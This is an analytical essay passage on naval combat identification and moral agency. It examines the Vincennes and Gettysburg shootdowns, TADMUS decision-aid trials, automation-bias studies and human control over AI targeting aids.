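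In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) objects to the claim that Aegis worked correctly. Rochlin treats the ship and its crew as one system, which failed when it shot down an airliner. This is a fair criticism of the Navy's satisfaction with its hardware, but it doesn't show that the crew had stopped thinking about meaning.

Rogers had plenty of meaningful information. He later listed more than a dozen reasons for thinking that the aircraft was hostile. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, its fighters had flown during the battle in April, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. The aircraft was also a few miles off the center of its airway, which was 20 miles wide but appeared on the large screen as a single line. Together these facts supported a coherent but false account in which a fighter was coming to help the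 boats.

The correct identification was also available to the crew. At 10:21 an officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it was "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment, but the crew kept treating the aircraft as an F-14.

Some of the crew of the Sides, which had simpler equipment, identified the aircraft as a regular airline flight. The captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat. Rochlin argues that his crew were free to try out different explanations of what they saw, while the crew of the Vincennes kept acting on the one they had already adopted. Rochlin also rejects stress as an excuse, because a warship's crew has to be able to work under it.

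The comparison between the ships is imperfect because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft wasn't flying straight at it. Carlson discounted the threat partly because an F-14 could do little against ships, so he may have thought that the aircraft was an F-14. Cox says that Carlson took it for an airliner and didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave Rogers better information. Either way, Carlson's crew also worked from radar and IFF, so relying on symbols can't by itself explain what went wrong on the Vincennes.

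Hew's best response is that a false story can grow from a mishandled symbol. Once a parked aircraft's reply has been labelled "F-14", everyone can reason sensibly from that label and still be wrong. This danger is real, but it concerns whether commanders' beliefs are true, which is the subject of his second condition. It doesn't support the first, because nothing in the record shows Rogers handling symbols without knowing what they stood for.

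The fixes the investigators proposed were also about truth. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted it to consider adding altitude to the large screens, which displayed position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. Crowe suggested displaying whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. With altitude on the large screen, Rogers could have checked the report of a descent at a glance. The recommendations don't mention reused track numbers.

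### What the case can settle about moral agency

The investigators couldn't recover what Rogers and his anti-air warfare officer had called up on their consoles, and the ship didn't record its internal voice circuits. Roberts thinks we may never know whether stress or track numbers better explain the false descent. Even better recordings wouldn't solve Hew's original problem, because they would show which buttons people pressed but not what they understood.

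If Fogarty is right about the IFF unit, this one case shows that a trained crew with working equipment can attach a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft and not notice before they fire. It can't show how often crews make such errors, because they may regularly mismatch symbols and correct them before anyone is hurt. Hew says he has established only that a hazard exists, and he bases even that on his philosophical argument.

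Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. That may excuse Rogers, but to say that he wasn't a moral agent when he fired, Hew would have to show that Rogers couldn't check what he was told. Rogers had a console that could show the aircraft's altitude, but he was fighting a gun battle and, by Crist's estimate, had less than a minute for the final decision. Hew's condition sets no minimum time a commander must have for a check to count as available.

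## Experiments and later incidents: would Hew's design advice help?

Hew draws practical advice from his two conditions. Designers should build systems that help commanders think about what the symbols mean, even when the battle discourages it. If a system turns meaning into symbols to pass it on, it should also help the receiver recover that meaning. Commanders should be able to check that their sensors work and that the crew are using them correctly.

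The advice about meaning draws on ergonomics. Mica Endsley's 1995 model divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An officer might see that a contact is at 7,000 feet and closing, understand that it is an airliner on its usual route, and expect it to keep climbing and pass overhead. Hew wants systems to support the highest level and also "story generation", a concept he takes from Gary Klein. If a contact looks like a hostile aircraft but an officer can't think of a plausible reason for one to be there, the officer will reject the idea. The Vincennes incident shows the risk of relying on this, because the crew had a plausible story that was false.

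Hew also asks ethicists to keep a "Moral View" of each system, a record of design choices that have moral consequences. He models it on the "Human Views" that ergonomists use to track how a design affects people. The record would include any object-inferencing sensor that the commander can't validate, and any point where the system turns meaning into symbols. It could become very long, since every icon on a display turns meaning into a symbol.

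Hew doesn't claim that his design advice would work, and he admits that "we lack a theory of treatment". Researchers can measure how accurately officers identify aircraft, how often they defer to a machine and how responsible they feel. None of these is moral agency in Hew's sense, because people can get the right answer by rote, or feel responsible without deserving any blame.

### How naval officers identify contacts

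For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about problems they had faced at sea. The interviews produced 14 incidents containing 183 decisions. In 103 of the decisions, the officers were working out what was going on, either by comparing the contact with ones they had met before (feature matching) or by building a story that explained what they saw.

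*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that, in this line of research, 87% of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation used feature matching and 12% used story generation. 94% of the time, commanders chose what to do by recognizing a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement.

So Hew wants to encourage something that officers do fairly rarely. The more common method might be syntactic in his sense, because John could follow a rule such as "fast, descending, no transponder reply, so hostile" without knowing what any of the words referred to. The Navy's researchers even built a display that did some of the matching automatically, using colored squares to show how well a contact's speed, altitude and other features fitted the pattern for a threat.

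But an officer who matches features usually knows what they are features of. A doctor who recognizes measles from a rash knows she is looking at a sick child, even if she doesn't construct a story about how the child caught it. Feature matching becomes syntactic only when the officer loses track of what the features stand for. Interviews can't show how often that happens, because someone looking back on an incident will naturally talk about aircraft and missiles, whatever was in their mind at the time.

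If Hew counted all feature matching as syntactic, he would have to deny that naval officers are moral agents in most of their work, which would be a good reason to reject his first condition. The 94% figure fits his worry better, since a preplanned tactic is a kind of rulebook. But an officer who picks a tactic because a missile is coming is still acting on a meaning.

### The decision aid the Navy built after the Vincennes

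The Navy responded to the shootdown with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In its early tests, experienced officers made mistakes like those on the Vincennes. They confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

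The researchers then built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who make a ship's combat decisions together. One panel plotted a contact's altitude and range over time, so the officers did not have to remember whether it had been climbing. Another supported story generation by listing the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions behind it. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, the officers might have to assume it was carrying a weapon.

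In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain that the display gave reasons, not just commands, because they thought officers deciding whether to fire should be able to verify the system's recommendations. (This is Susan Hutchins, not the Hutchins who wrote about distributed cognition.) For the same reason, they let officers call up the raw data on any contact. Hew gave very similar advice much later, for a different reason.

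Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the aid with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, two with the aid and two without, in varied order. At set times the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. The aid did not change how many contacts they warned or illuminated with radar.

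The teams also tended to ask about ambiguous orders, such as those with a wrong track number, more often when they had the aid, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and may have been chance. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the aid made officers more precise about which track they meant, which encouraged others to question unclear references. That habit might have helped when Rogers asked about track 4474.

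The trial is fairly good evidence that a better display helps, because the same teams worked with and without it. It is weaker evidence for Hew's particular advice. The researchers tested all the panels together, and the officers mostly used the ones designed for a quick look, so story generation may have contributed little. The teams' actions also improved most clearly when they were defending against real threats, whereas the Vincennes faced no threat from the air. Officers thought the panel of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but this was their opinion, not a count of mistaken attacks.

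The trial provides no evidence about Hew's second condition. The simulator fed its data directly into the aid, so the researchers weren't testing whether officers could discover that a sensor was faulty.

### Having a check and using it

The second condition requires only that commanders be *able* to check their sensors, but people often fail to use the checks available to them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) discuss this as "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without looking further, and describe two flight simulator studies from the 1990s.

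In one experiment, Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave some participants a computer aid and told them that it could be wrong, but that the other instruments were completely accurate. When the aid failed to announce a problem, these participants noticed it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who faced the same problems without the aid.

The other was a small NASA study of crews dealing with engine damage. An automated checklist suggested shutting down engine 1, although the ordinary gauges showed that engine 2 was in worse condition. Three quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the automated checklist also tended to discuss much less information before deciding.

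These studies compare people with and without automation, so they can show that a design changes how much people check. Nobody in them was firing a weapon, so we can't use them to estimate how often a warship's crew would make the same mistake.

They also create a problem for Hew, who holds commanders accountable for skipping checks they could have made. Suppose a designer knows that an aid will reduce the share of problems people notice from 97% to 59%, and installs it anyway. The designer surely bears some responsibility for what people miss, even though every gauge is in plain view. Hew's condition doesn't account for this, because it depends only on whether a check is available. It would be more useful to consider how likely a trained crew is to make the check in time.

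French and Lindsay count the Vincennes as a case of automation bias. They write that Aegis misidentified the airliner as an F-14 and that nobody in the command crew disagreed. But in the official record, a person attached the F-14 label, and an officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. The anti-air warfare officer made almost the opposite mistake by trusting his colleagues over his console.

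### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it and survived. The second missile narrowly missed another jet. The Gettysburg, which also carried Aegis, had been defending the carrier's group against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Its crew mistook the jets for Houthi cruise missiles.

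Sailors told the Navy's investigators that the ship's identification equipment (IFF) had been having frequent faults of several kinds, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been performing badly, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. A new watch took over in the combat information center while the jets were returning. These operators didn't know that the IFF had malfunctioned, The Washington Times (2025) reports, and they saw the jets as unknown contacts. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

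This is a much clearer example of the hazard in Hew's second condition than anything on the Vincennes. A missing IFF reply can mean that an aircraft didn't answer or that the ship's own equipment has failed. Operators who don't know whether the equipment is working can't tell which.

It is less clear that the captain failed the condition. The investigators found that he had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. But they also called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrote that he had "the ability to have understood and mitigated" both the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency. Even if he didn't know the IFF was down that night, for Hew that ability is enough to leave him accountable for not knowing.

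The captain also had far more time than Rogers to find out, because the systems had been failing for weeks. He only had to learn that on his ship a missing reply was poor evidence that an aircraft was hostile, and make sure each new watch knew it too. He could do both without diagnosing the fault.

Other people shared the responsibility. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. No captain could have fixed that software at sea. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the carrier's group. Hew expects responsibility to spread to designers and senior officers in this way, but here the captain was still held responsible.

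A Moral View might have helped if it had recorded that captains depend on IFF replies and need to know when the equipment fails. But some of the Gettysburg's sailors already knew about the faults, and that knowledge didn't reach the people on watch. Another document wouldn't have solved that unless somebody had a duty to act on it, and Hew doesn't say who would have that duty.

The equipment was only part of the problem. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up when they see a mistake). It doesn't mention IFF. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators also found that people on watch across the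 group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

The crew's false story was again plausible. The Houthis had been firing drones and missiles that night, and people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Nobody from the ship had helped plan the strike. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of the watch didn't understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. A display that helps officers build stories would have been of limited use to people who didn't know the flight plan.

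The investigators knew how the night had ended when they judged what the captain should have understood, so they could easily have overestimated how obvious the danger was. Still, the incident shows that a modern warship can go into battle without the people on watch knowing that its means of identification is broken. We can't tell from this incident how much a warning on the display would have helped, because the crew also missed other signs that the jets were friendly.

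### AI decision aids in targeting

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) describes how militaries increasingly use AI to support decisions about targets. Some systems combine data from many sensors, some predict what will happen and some recommend a course of action, so they infer far more than a radar does.

AI outputs are also harder to check. Rogers could have compared the report of a descent with a single number on his console. Militaries adopt AI aids partly because there is too much data for people to review, so a user who tried to verify every output would lose much of the benefit. Bode adds that the outputs often lack the context needed to understand human behavior, and that people defer to machines more readily under stress. A person who approves each strike may then be "ornamental", giving only the appearance of control.

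Such a system could pass Hew's practical test even if its user couldn't tell whether a particular recommendation was wrong. An aid that listed the evidence for and against each recommendation, as the TADMUS prototype did, would give the user something specific to check, but the flight simulator studies suggest that many users still wouldn't check it.
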